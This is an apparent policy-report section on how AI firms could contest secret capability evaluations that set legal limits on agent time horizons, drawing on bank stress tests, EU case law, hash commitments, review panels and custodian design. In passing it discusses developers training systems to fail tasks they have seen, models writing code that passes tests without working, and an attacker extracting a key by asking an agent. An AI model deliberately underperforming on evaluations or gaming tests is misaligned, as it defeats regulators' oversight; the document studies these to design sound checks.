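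The Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules are much the same as the proposals, according to a Chinese news report (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). From 2028 the Fed will also average two years' results when it sets each buffer. It chose that date so that the average would include only models on which the public had commented. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

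Barr cast the only vote against. He had argued in 2025 that banks would object to anything in the models that raised their requirements and keep quiet about anything that lowered them, so comments would push capital down year after year. He calculated that three of the revised models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Fed answered that changes to a fourth model, for banks' revenue, would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

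Some evidence supports his other main warning, that public comment would make the test slow and outdated. In February 2026 the Fed kept the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that this froze requirements at outdated levels. A year's delay is tolerable in bank regulation, because banks' portfolios change fairly slowly, but not in AI regulation.

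Some critics would rather remove the legal consequences than the secrecy. Barr proposed separating the stress test from binding capital requirements, according to Banking Dive. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, made a similar argument after the final vote, saying supervisors should use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. The equivalent for AI would be to let a time horizon measured on secret tasks trigger an investigation, but to base any ban on evidence that the firm can see.

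The Fed changed its rules before any court had ruled on the banks' claim, so the case sets no legal precedent, but it is a useful warning. The Fed had run the test for more than a decade, had strong reasons for secrecy and was regulating an industry with a history of costly failures. It still gave up most of the secrecy once the test set a binding number and the banks sued.

### Why a bank model is not a test task

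Publishing a bank model does much less damage than publishing the tasks would, although an AI firm would cite the Fed's reforms as a reason to publish them. A bank that knows the formulas has to change what it owns to get a better result. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 7% in a severe recession, but the model projects a loss of 7% on the first and 4% on the second. A bank that moves $50 billion from the first to the second cuts its projected losses by $1.5 billion without reducing its risk. But it has to hold those loans, and the Fed can see them. Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor as vice chair for supervision, argued in 2018 that supervisors could police such moves through regular examinations.

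A developer that has seen a task could train its system to fail that task, and the regulator would have nothing comparable to a bank's regular reports to reveal it. The task would then be useless for measuring that developer's systems, whereas a published loan model still works on any bank that hasn't rearranged its portfolio to suit it.

The stress-test scenario is a better parallel for the tasks, and the Fed protects it by releasing it after the date on which it measures banks' balance sheets. It used to test each bank's balance sheet as of 31 December and announce the scenario by the following February, too late for a bank to sell its riskiest loans before the test date. Under the 2025 proposals, the Fed would publish a draft scenario by 15 October, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025), and would move the balance-sheet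 date to 30 September, so banks would still learn the scenario after that date.

A custodian could do something similar by storing an exact copy of the system before showing the firm anything, so that the firm couldn't alter the disputed result. But the Fed can easily write a new recession scenario next year, while the custodian would have to replace the tasks the firm had seen before measuring its next system.

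The Fed's reforms are therefore a good argument for publishing a detailed specification, which corresponds to the Fed's models, but a weak argument for publishing the tasks. Barr's phrase about handing out the questions fits AI tasks better than the models he was defending.

### The right to a defence in the EU

In the EU, a firm would rely on Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution takes a measure against them, to see their file, and to be given reasons for the decision. Access to the file is limited by legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy.

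Before the European Commission fines a firm for running a cartel, it sends the firm its objections and lets it see the case file, except for other firms' business secrets and the Commission's internal papers. If the Commission relies on a document that it hasn't disclosed, the EU courts disregard that document as evidence. If judges applied this rule to a secret task suite and treated the tasks as undisclosed evidence, a ban based on a time horizon might have nothing left to support it. The regulator would have to persuade them that the evidence was the results, which the firm had received.

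The nearest EU case is *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019). In January 2013 the Commission blocked the American delivery company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT Express, partly because a statistical model predicted that prices would rise. The Commission had discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS, but it used a final version that UPS never saw. The EU's General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment. UPS only had to show that it might have defended itself better with the final model, not that the decision would have gone the other way.

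An AI regulator that corrects its curve fitting between the preliminary and final results should therefore send the firm the new version and wait for a reply. The case also shows that winning late can do a firm little good. By the time UPS won, its competitor FedEx had bought TNT, and in 2022 the General Court rejected UPS's claim for more than €1.7 billion in damages.

EU courts accept some secret evidence in security cases. In *Commission v Kadi* (2013), about a Saudi businessman on a sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that judges could examine confidential evidence that the person affected couldn't see, but had to decide whether the reasons for secrecy were sound and whether a summary would be enough for a fair defence. Judges could treat secret test tasks the same way, but they would need technical help to tell whether a scoring program was wrong.

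Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code, but must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider whose model the Commission has classed as carrying systemic risk can ask for a reassessment, but normally only after six months.

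These provisions don't settle whether a firm may see the evaluation's tasks, so the answer would have to come from the Charter and cases like UPS's. The Act borrows a deadline from the EU's general rules on unsafe products, which normally give a firm at least ten working days to respond before the authority acts. A firm given only the minimum would barely have time to repeat a measurement like METR's, even if it had all the tasks.

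## How could a firm check its result while the tasks stay secret?

A firm that can't read the tasks can still check much of the work behind its result. Seven arrangements could help, but they catch different mistakes, so a regulator would need to combine several. The cheapest must be in place before the test.

### Practice forms and task-by-task results

Before the secret test, a firm can run a practice form, which is a public set, like AILuminate's, with the same scoring rules and scaffolds as the secret suite. The firm may find that the token limit is too low, that its model can't use one of the tools, or that scoring faults affect many tasks. When METR (2026) tried the developers' own coding tools as scaffolds in February 2026, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR had to re-score those runs. But a firm can't use a practice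 form to find out whether a particular secret task is broken.

Firms should also raise objections to the scaffold at this stage, because nobody can reliably predict its effect. In METR's comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of resampled datasets, which is no better than chance. Yet *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that switching to Claude Code raised the same model's score from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. With the slope from earlier examples (b = 0.6), that gain would make a time horizon about six times longer. The older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 percentage points worse with Claude Code. The custodian therefore has to compare scaffolds again for each new model, and a firm that takes part in the comparison will have fewer grounds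 to object afterwards.

After the test, the custodian can give the firm one line of results per task, without the task's text. Each line would give a code for the task, the kind of work, the human time and the number of people it is based on, the outcomes of all six runs, and any change a reviewer made to a score. METR already publishes its raw results, which let Nguyen and Fithian refit its curves.

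The firm can use these lines to find mistakes in the calculation. It also needs the weights, because METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a task from a family of four counts half as much as one that is alone in its family. The firm can also look for implausible results. A system with a 21-hour horizon should succeed on an 80-hour task about 24% of the time, so six successes out of six would suggest that the scoring is too lax or the human time too long, though the lines can't show which.

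The lines reveal little about the tasks if the custodian gives each firm different codes. With shared codes, firms could pool their results and work out which tasks matter most near the threshold.

### Sealing the tasks with a hash

A firm may also suspect that the custodian changed a task or a human completion time after seeing the result. The custodian can rule this out with a cryptographic commitment made before the test, which fixes the tasks and times without revealing them.

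The commitment relies on a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. There is no known practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a second file with the same string.

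Before testing, the custodian would package each task's instructions, files, scoring program and human times with a long random string, called a salt, then hash the package and publish the hash. Without the salt, someone who suspected that a task came from a particular public exercise could hash that exercise and compare. When the custodian later publishes the package, anyone can hash it and check the result against the published hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) says that such a commitment must reveal nothing about the content, and that nobody should be able to match it to different content later.

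Several organisations already use this kind of technique. Anthropic lists hashes of software vulnerabilities that its models have found, so that outsiders can check the details it publishes later. The list had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, and a custodian should do the same with tasks it drops. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. In a legal dispute, a custodian would need someone else to date its commitment, which it could arrange by printing the hashes in the Federal Register.

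In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions in mathematics as a test for AI (*First Proof*) and kept the answers encrypted. According to Scientific American, the answers would decrypt just before midnight on 13 February. The mathematicians couldn't then adjust their answers to fit the AI systems' output. For tests of AI agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also suggests using commitments to verify that confidential inputs haven't changed.

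The custodian should commit to the list of tasks on the form, the analysis program and the rules for restarts, as well as to the tasks themselves. If it hashed only a pool of 500 tasks, it could choose 60 of them after seeing how a system behaved, and the test would be unfair even though every hash matched.

A commitment can show that a task hasn't changed, but not that it was good. To judge quality, outsiders need to see at least some of the tasks. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes how to choose them fairly. The custodian registers its hashes with several independent servers. A public service releases a new random number every three seconds, and the number released two rounds after the commitment determines which tasks the custodian must reveal. The custodian can't pick its best tasks, because it commits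 before anyone knows the number.

Karamuk and colleagues calculate that opening a tenth of a dataset will catch at least one faulty item more than 99% of the time if there are 50, but only 10% of the time if there is one. If six tasks were opened from a form of 60, the sample would include a faulty task about 90% of the time with 18 faulty tasks in the form, and 28% of the time with three. Random sampling is therefore a good check on a careless custodian, but it wouldn't help much in a dispute about three tasks.

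The custodian could also cheat by registering several versions of the list and showing only the one with the most favorable draw. If ten of 1,000 items were faulty, five secret attempts would raise its chance of hiding every fault from 35% to 88%. Karamuk and colleagues prevent this by fixing the audit's name in advance and asking the servers which list they registered under that name.

A hash can also show which software ran during a test. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. Before uploading anything, each side could check a signed hash of the software in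 the enclave. In a dispute, a hash like this could prove which scaffold and settings the custodian had used without revealing the tasks to the firm.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that the evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code and that Google's own services signed and verified the hash. A regulator testing a Google model would need to remove that dependence on Google. The pilot also used a small model on a single graphics processor and short prompts, which are much easier to run in an enclave than week-long agent tasks. Trask and colleagues say the main bottlenecks are now legal agreements and code review.

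### Publishing retired tasks

Once a form goes out of use, the custodian can publish its tasks, scoring programs and results by a date fixed in the law, except for any anchor tasks it still needs. New York's truth-in-testing law worked this way, though it required publication much sooner. Outsiders can then check the commitment and find faults that a firm under a ceiling would have no reason to report, such as a scoring program that rejected good work. Rivals and independent researchers do have reason to look for such faults.

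The drawback is delay. If a form lasts ten months, as METR's suites have, a firm banned in the first month would wait most of a year to see the tasks. The law should still let the firm reopen its case then, because a late correction can clear a system and may support a claim for compensation.

### Outsiders who may read the tasks

During a dispute, an expert could read the contested tasks on the firm's behalf under a protective order, in which a court or regulator limits who may see confidential material. Detroit Edison offered its union this kind of arrangement, which the US Supreme Court considered in 1979. US patent lawsuits often use a stricter version, in which an outside expert reads the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection and may print only a few pages.

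For AI tasks, the firm could choose an expert vetted by the custodian, and the expert would agree not to work for any AI developer for a year or two. The expert would first check the tasks against their published hashes, then look for lax scoring programs, unclear instructions and implausible human completion times. This would expose the contested tasks to one person.

The expert also has to report to the firm without revealing the tasks. METR faced a similar problem in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although there the firm held the secrets. METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The expert could give the firm a similar table, so the firm's lawyers would at least know what kind of evidence they were missing.

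Someone neutral then has to decide whether a task was faulty. This could be a panel of three engineers with no ties to the firm or the custodian, who could remove flawed tasks and order a new calculation. The panel would need a published standard for what counts as a flaw. *Relic* (2026) suggests a good one, that a task may have hidden test cases but not hidden requirements. For example, if the instructions ask a program to handle two file formats, the scoring program may try any file in those formats, but it may not fail the program for not handling a third.

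The panel shouldn't know which firm's system it is judging or how each decision would affect the result. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had seven AI models grade answers with and without knowing which model had written them. On one politically sensitive topic, one grader scored answers from the Indian model Sarvam M seven points higher when it knew the author. This was a pilot with 58 questions and many comparisons, so some of the differences are probably chance, and the graders weren't human. Their remedy would still suit a panel. Each grader publishes a hash of its score combined with a salt before learning which model wrote the answer, so it can't change the score afterwards.

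Regrading can change a result a great deal. After the change of scaffold on CORE-Bench, the benchmark's team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks that the automatic grader had marked wrong, and removed one task because a dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%. The team had missed these faults partly because the best agents scored only about 20% when it built the benchmark, and few got far enough to trigger them.

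All of those corrections raised the score, so a firm under a ceiling would have had no reason to ask for them. A panel that reviewed only the tasks a firm contested would push measured horizons down over time. So for every success the firm contests, the panel should also examine a failure the custodian chooses.

### Measuring again

The custodian could also ask a second accredited tester to repeat the measurement on a stored copy of the system. Anti-doping testers do something similar by splitting an athlete's urine sample between two bottles. If the first tests positive, the athlete can have the laboratory test the second, and if that doesn't confirm the result, the case is normally dropped.

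A second tester using the same tasks can catch mistakes in hosting, restarts and the review for cheating. Checking whether the first form was an unlucky selection requires a parallel form, but two forms of 60 tasks typically give horizons about 43% apart even when nobody makes a mistake. The law should therefore require the regulator to average the two results instead of letting the firm keep the better one. Suppose the limit is 20 hours and a system would average 25 hours over all possible forms. Its chance of passing is 19% on one form, 34% if it needs to pass on only one of two, and 11% if the regulator averages the two results.

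The table compares the seven arrangements for a form of 60 tasks that each take a person about 20 hours. Under the earlier assumptions about pay and failed attempts, the form would cost about $1.2 million, or $20,000 per task. The delays and the other costs are rough estimates.

| Arrangement | Mistakes it can catch | Tasks exposed | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice form | Faults in the setup, scaffold or answer format | Practice tasks only | None | $400,000 for 20 new tasks, little if the tasks are retired ones |
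| Task-by-task results | Wrong calculations, implausible results | None | A few days | Almost nothing |
| Publishing retired tasks | Any fault outsiders can spot | The old form, after use | Up to a year | Little, since the form needed replacing anyway |
| Cleared expert | Bad scoring, unclear instructions, doubtful human times | Contested tasks, to one person | One to two weeks | $15,000 |
| Second tester | Errors by the first tester, or an unlucky form | Possibly a whole parallel form | Two to four weeks | $360,000 for computing, plus up to $1.2 million if the form is used up |
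| Review panel | Faults in the tasks it examines | Twice the number contested, to three people | About two weeks | $20,000 |
| Commitment | Changes made after the test began | None until retirement | None | Almost nothing |

### A dispute at 21 hours

Suppose a law has no safety margin and bans the release of any system with a time horizon over 20 hours. The custodian reports 21 hours for a firm's new system, which passed 30 of 60 tasks that each take people about 21 hours. The firm says the custodian mis-scored three tasks and used a poor scaffold.

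The firm's engineers first recalculate the horizon from the task-by-task results, which takes an afternoon. They also get 21 hours, so the arithmetic isn't in dispute.

The scaffold comes next, because if the custodian has to change it, every run must be repeated and the three tasks may no longer matter. A better scaffold would lengthen the horizon, which would hurt the firm, so the firm's complaint could reasonably mean that the scaffold was unlike its product. Triframe, one of METR's scaffolds, has parallel agents propose and rate possible actions before each step, and METR gave GPT-5 a budget of 16 million tokens per run with it. A firm could say that the products it sells are simpler.

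If the law measures what a system can do with good tools, the complaint fails, because customers can build such a scaffold themselves. If it measures the product as sold, the firm should have shown on the practice form that its own scaffold gave a different result, and the custodian would then have used that scaffold. A firm that skipped the practice form should need a good reason to raise the complaint now.

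The cleared expert then reads the three tasks and confirms that they match their hashes. They are all tasks the system passed, since those are the only scoring mistakes that would help the firm. The expert argues that all three scoring programs accept bad work. The custodian picks three failed tasks for the panel to examine as well. The outcome depends on what the panel finds and on whether it re-scores a faulty task or removes it:

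| Panel's decision | Tasks passed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All six scores stand | 30 of 60 | 21.0 hours |
| One success becomes a failure | 29 of 60 | 19.4 hours |
| One success removed from the form | 29 of 59 | 20.2 hours |
| Three successes become failures | 27 of 60 | 16.7 hours |
| Three successes removed from the form | 27 of 57 | 18.6 hours |
| One success becomes a failure, two failures become successes | 31 of 60 | 22.7 hours |

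If the panel finds one faulty success, the system is legal if the panel re-scores the task and illegal if it removes the task. The law has to set the rule before any dispute. Re-scoring is better when the panel can tell whether the work was correct, because it keeps the evidence. Removal makes sense when the instructions were so unclear that nobody can say what a correct answer is.

If the panel leaves the result close to the 20-hour limit, the firm can ask for a second measurement, but this may not settle much. A system that would average exactly 21 hours over every form the custodian could build would still measure under 20 hours on a new form about 42% of the time. The custodian would need about 74 forms, or more than 4,400 tasks, to be 95% confident that such a system was over the limit. Since checking can't settle the question at a reasonable cost, the law needs a safety margin. With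 the 30-hour margin suggested earlier, the regulator would not have acted on a result of 21 hours.

The expert and the panel also could not tell from three tasks whether the custodian's baseliners were unusually slow. And nobody could be certain that the system had performed as well as it could, though the firm is unlikely to raise that objection.

### The strongest objection from each side

Firms will object that an expert who can't talk to their engineers can't defend the firm. The expert may see that a scoring program accepted a model's work, while only the engineers know that this model often writes code that passes tests without doing what it should. Britain faces a similar problem in national security cases, where a lawyer called a special advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person affected after seeing the secret evidence. In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009),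 the European Court of Human Rights held that this could be fair only if the person knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions.

The firm would get a description of each contested task, covering the kind of work, what the scoring program checked and roughly what the model did. The expert could talk freely to the engineers before reading the tasks, and could send them written questions afterwards if the custodian approved the wording. This would help with most faults, but not those that depend on a detail the expert doesn't recognise as important.

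Regulators will object that every contest uses up tasks. Even if the firm never reads a task, it learns something from the description and the panel's reasons, so the custodian should stop using that task to measure the firm's systems. Replacing three tasks costs only $60,000, but a firm that contested all 30 of its successes would use up half the form, and would learn from the contest even if it lost. The law could limit how many tasks a firm may contest and make it pay to replace any that the panel upholds.

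The objections conflict, because anything that helps the engineers also reveals more about the tasks. For 20-hour tasks, the firm has the better argument, since the regulator can buy more tasks but the firm cannot make up for a poor defence. For month-long tasks, the arguments are much more evenly matched, because each task costs $167,000 and takes many months to replace.

### Can the firm sell the system during the contest?

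In both the US and the EU, an agency's order usually stays in force during a court challenge unless the agency or a court suspends it. American judges consider how likely the firm is to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, and how a suspension would affect others and the public. Without more specific legislation, judges would decide each case with little guidance about time horizons.

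If firms could keep selling until a contest ended, every firm over the limit would contest its result, because a 60-day contest would give it 60 more days of sales. If firms always had to stop selling during a contest, a custodian could harm a firm by working slowly.

A system that isn't yet on sale should stay off the market during the contest, as it would after a cancelled measurement, because the firm loses only time and the public avoids a risk that might be hard to reverse. Whether a system already on sale can stay there could depend on how far over the limit it is. If the limit is 20 hours, a system measured between 20 and 30 hours could stay on sale during the contest, while one above 30 hours would have to come off the market, since a measurement error that large is unlikely. The regulator could add conditions, such as keeping records of long autonomous runs and taking on no new customers.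 It should never let the firm publish the system's weights during the contest, because nobody could recall them if the firm lost.

The panel should have a deadline of perhaps 30 days. If the custodian causes a delay beyond that, a system waiting for release could go on sale under the same conditions, provided it measured below 30 hours. If the firm causes the delay, the restrictions should stay. The firm may prefer to end the contest by submitting a weaker version of its system. The custodian would then have to measure that version on tasks that weren't part of the contest, and check that the firm hadn't trained it to do badly on the kinds of work the contest revealed.

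## Who should hold the tasks?

A firm can contest its result fairly only if whoever holds the tasks is competent and neither works for the firm nor has a grudge against it. Four kinds of body could hold the tasks: a government agency, a contractor, a standards body, or a consortium that includes the AI firms. An agency should probably own the tasks and answer for the results, while specialists write the tasks and someone else hears appeals.

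### A government agency

An agency has the strongest legal position. It can publish the specification as law, order a firm to submit its system, and defend the result in court. It also doesn't depend on AI firms for money.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, where the federal bills of 2026 would put their regulator. In its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI used some private benchmarks it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote Inspect, the testing software that METR adopted in January 2026. The EU's AI Office can already demand access to a firm's model.

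CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office aren't ready to hold the tasks. The first two test models through voluntary agreements, and NIST, which houses CAISI, isn't a regulator. The AI Office buys some of its expertise from outside groups, including METR, which it contracted to help assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The main weakness of an agency is that a president or minister who dislikes a firm could pressure the officials who measure it. This worry already affects legislation. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted and that now wants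 to protect itself. A government may also be a large customer of the firms it measures. Committing to the tasks by hash would stop officials from swapping them after a result, but officials could still choose which firm to measure first, so the law should set the order and the deadlines.

An agency isn't automatically more secure than a private body. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. But an agency can keep tasks on classified networks and prosecute employees who leak them.

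There is a working precedent in the US, where the Federal Aviation Administration writes the questions for pilots' written exams and hires a company to run the test centres. Its job is easier than an AI task custodian's, because a question about weather charts costs little to replace.

### Can a rival simply ask for the tasks?

Anyone, including a rival firm, can request a US agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. None of the Act's nine exemptions clearly covers test tasks.

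Exemption 2 used to look suitable because courts let agencies use it to withhold material that would help people evade the rules. But in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held that it covers only personnel matters, such as pay and leave, so the Navy couldn't use it to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington State.

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Tasks that a contractor wrote and keeps confidential might qualify, but tasks that the agency's own staff wrote probably wouldn't. Exemption 7(E) protects techniques for law enforcement investigations if disclosure could help people get around the law. A regulator's test suite fits that description fairly well, but the agency must have compiled the records for law enforcement. CAISI would find that hard to show while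 it has no enforcement powers.

Congress can remove the doubt through Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute protects. A new statute must expressly cite the exemption, so a general promise of confidentiality wouldn't be enough. California's public records law already exempts test questions and scoring keys for licensing exams, and a legislature could copy that wording. The exemption should expire when the custodian retires a form, or it would also hide badly written tasks permanently.

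In the UK, an institute holding the tasks could refuse a freedom of information request if disclosure would harm its regulatory work or someone's commercial interests, but it would have to weigh that harm against the public interest in each case. Parliament can remove that requirement by statute. In 2022 it put a research agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, entirely outside the Freedom of Information Act, though a body holding test tasks doesn't need that much secrecy.

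Leaving the tasks with a private contractor is another way to keep them from being released under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that data from a privately run, federally funded study weren't agency records because the agency had never obtained them. But an agency that has never held the tasks can't check them or give them to a new contractor.

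### A contractor

The main argument for a contractor is skill. METR has built more time-horizon suites than anyone else and can probably hire people the government can't attract on its pay scale. Money is less of a problem than it was. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, enough to pay for seven month-long forms if METR spent the money on nothing else.

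METR has also shown that it will criticise firms it works with. METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier firms' employees.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, would probably disqualify METR. That is a fair standard for a body whose measurements could get a product banned. But the field is small, and a rule against having friends at AI firms might exclude most of the people able to write the tasks. It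 would be more practical to bar people with close personal ties to a firm's staff from decisions about that firm.

Security is a more serious weakness. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker found a researcher's agent dashboard on the public internet. A bug had disabled its login protection, and the attacker got the key to METR's account for public models by asking an agent for it. The attacker used the key for three weeks and ran up about $600,000 of usage. METR didn't notice sooner because it was accustomed to heavy usage and strange errors, and because it wasn't paying for the tokens.

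In May, financially motivated hackers probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database query tool that could have given outsiders access to unpublished results, including some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that attackers had read any sensitive data, and has since hired a security lead and isolated its public applications. METR deserves credit for publishing all this. But its secrets will be worth far more to attackers once its measurements determine which products can be sold, so a contract would have to specify the security in detail.

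Federal agencies usually have to hold a competition before awarding a contract, and a losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide while the contract is normally on hold. At the November 2026 pace, time horizons would almost double in that time. The government should own the tasks from the start, because a contractor that owned them could take them away when its contract ended.

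California's bar exam shows what can go wrong when several contractors share the work. To save money, the State Bar stopped buying multiple-choice questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, a nonprofit that supplies most US states, and hired Kaplan to write new ones for the February 2025 exam. Meazure Learning delivered the exam, and its platform crashed for many candidates. The State Bar then revealed that its own psychometric adviser, whose job included judging whether the questions were reliable, had written some of them with the help of AI. The state supreme court ordered a return to the national questions for the next exam, and the State Bar sued Meazure.

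A contractor also needs protection from lawsuits by the firms it measures. US law bars most damages claims against the federal government over its officials' policy judgments, so a firm with a wrongly banned product would look for someone else to sue. A contractor that follows the government's instructions shares some of that immunity, but in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016) the Supreme Court refused it to a marketing company accused of ignoring the Navy's instructions about whom to text. A firm could similarly accuse the contractor of ignoring instructions, for example by restarting a test without authorisation. No nonprofit would risk a $500 million claim for lost sales for a $10 million contract, and agencies generally can't promise unlimited reimbursement without permission from Congress. The statute should therefore cap the contractor's liability except for deliberate misconduct.

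Medical licensing is the best precedent for a private test owner. Two nonprofits, the National Board of Medical Examiners and the Federation of State Medical Boards, own the USMLE and guard its questions, while state boards decide who gets a licence. Candidates pay for the exam, but each one is too small a customer to influence the owners. A private custodian of AI tasks might have only six customers, each of which could be large enough to influence it.

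### A standards body

ISO, ASTM and the European standards organisations know how to write a technical method that competitors and regulators will all accept. That makes them good candidates to write the general parts of the specification, such as how to treat failed human attempts or calculate a safety margin.

Standards bodies would be poor at holding the tasks. Their business is publishing documents, and new ISO standards often take about three years. At the pace of November 2026, time horizons would double ten times in that period. Their committees also include employees of the firms that the standards affect. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. An employee of a dominant maker of boiler safety devices had used a position on a society committee to help produce a letter suggesting that a new competitor's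 device was unsafe, and the maker's salesmen showed the letter to customers.

The closest precedent is the United States Pharmacopeia, a private nonprofit whose standards for the strength and purity of medicines have force under federal law. It also keeps reference samples that laboratories use to check drugs. But it sells those samples to the laboratories, including drug makers, whereas a time-horizon suite has to stay hidden from the firms whose models it measures.

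### A consortium

Members of a consortium can share the cost of a suite and contribute engineers, and they are more likely to accept the results. The precedent is MLCommons, which has run AILuminate this way. AILuminate's hidden prompts have stayed useful enough for outsiders to borrow. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how an independent auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used them to test a Google model in the enclave pilot of August 2026.

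The weakness of an industry consortium is that its members are the firms being tested. Google, Meta and Nvidia, for example, helped found MLCommons. A legal ceiling on time horizons would give all the members an interest in a test that produces short ones. A consortium could let firms pay without letting them see the tasks or vote on them, but it would then be a contractor funded by the firms it tests.

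| | Agency | Contractor | Standards body | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Can use classified networks, but needs an exemption from records requests | Depends on the contract | Little experience of secret tests | Has kept prompts hidden, though from its own members |
| Technical skill | Growing | Strongest | Good on methods, weak on agent tasks | Strong |
| Independence from firms | Strong, but exposed to politicians | Good if firms don't pay | Firms' employees sit on committees | Weak |
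| Funding | Annual budgets | Can lapse with the contract | Sales and fees | Members' fees |
| Accountability | Courts and legislature | Through the agency | Limited | Limited |

### What a private custodian may not decide

US courts limit how much government power a private body can exercise. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a coal law because it let large producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Private bodies may still help an agency, as long as the agency makes the decision. Judges disagree about how closely the agency must supervise them.

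In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing. The Fifth Circuit struck this down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) couldn't change the rules, and Congress then gave the FTC that power. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the authority's role in writing rules but rejected its power to investigate and punish. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the amended law. Later in 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers, probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision.

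In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court was more permissive. A private company estimates how much money a federal telephone subsidy needs, and its figures take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the arrangement because the company only advises and the commission can change the figures. The Court then told the Fifth and Eighth Circuits to reconsider the racing cases.

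A private custodian could therefore report a horizon of 31 hours, but an automatic ban would be risky. The agency should review each result, with the power to reject it, before any product has to leave the market. It also needs a few people with enough expertise to disagree with the custodian. If it approved every result without being able to check any, a court might reasonably conclude that the custodian was making the decisions.

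EU law has a similar limit. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), a case about two Belgian private-law bodies that ran a scrap metal levy, the Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise. Running a fixed procedure fits that description better than choosing the mix of tasks does.

### FrontierMath and the problem of who pays

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this publicly until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness.

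OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch kept back. It had agreed verbally not to train on them. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, below the score OpenAI had reported. The released model was a different version with less computing power, and the problem set had changed too, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating. But outsiders had no way to determine whether OpenAI had cheated. A firm under a legal ceiling could do more harm with that access.

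A custodian can depend on AI companies even if it takes no cash from them. METR uses large amounts of free tokens from AI companies, and AVERI refuses their money but accepts credits for using their models. The computing for one measurement costs perhaps $360,000, so a company could halt its own test by ending its donations. The law should require companies to supply the computing for a measurement or fund the custodian to buy it.

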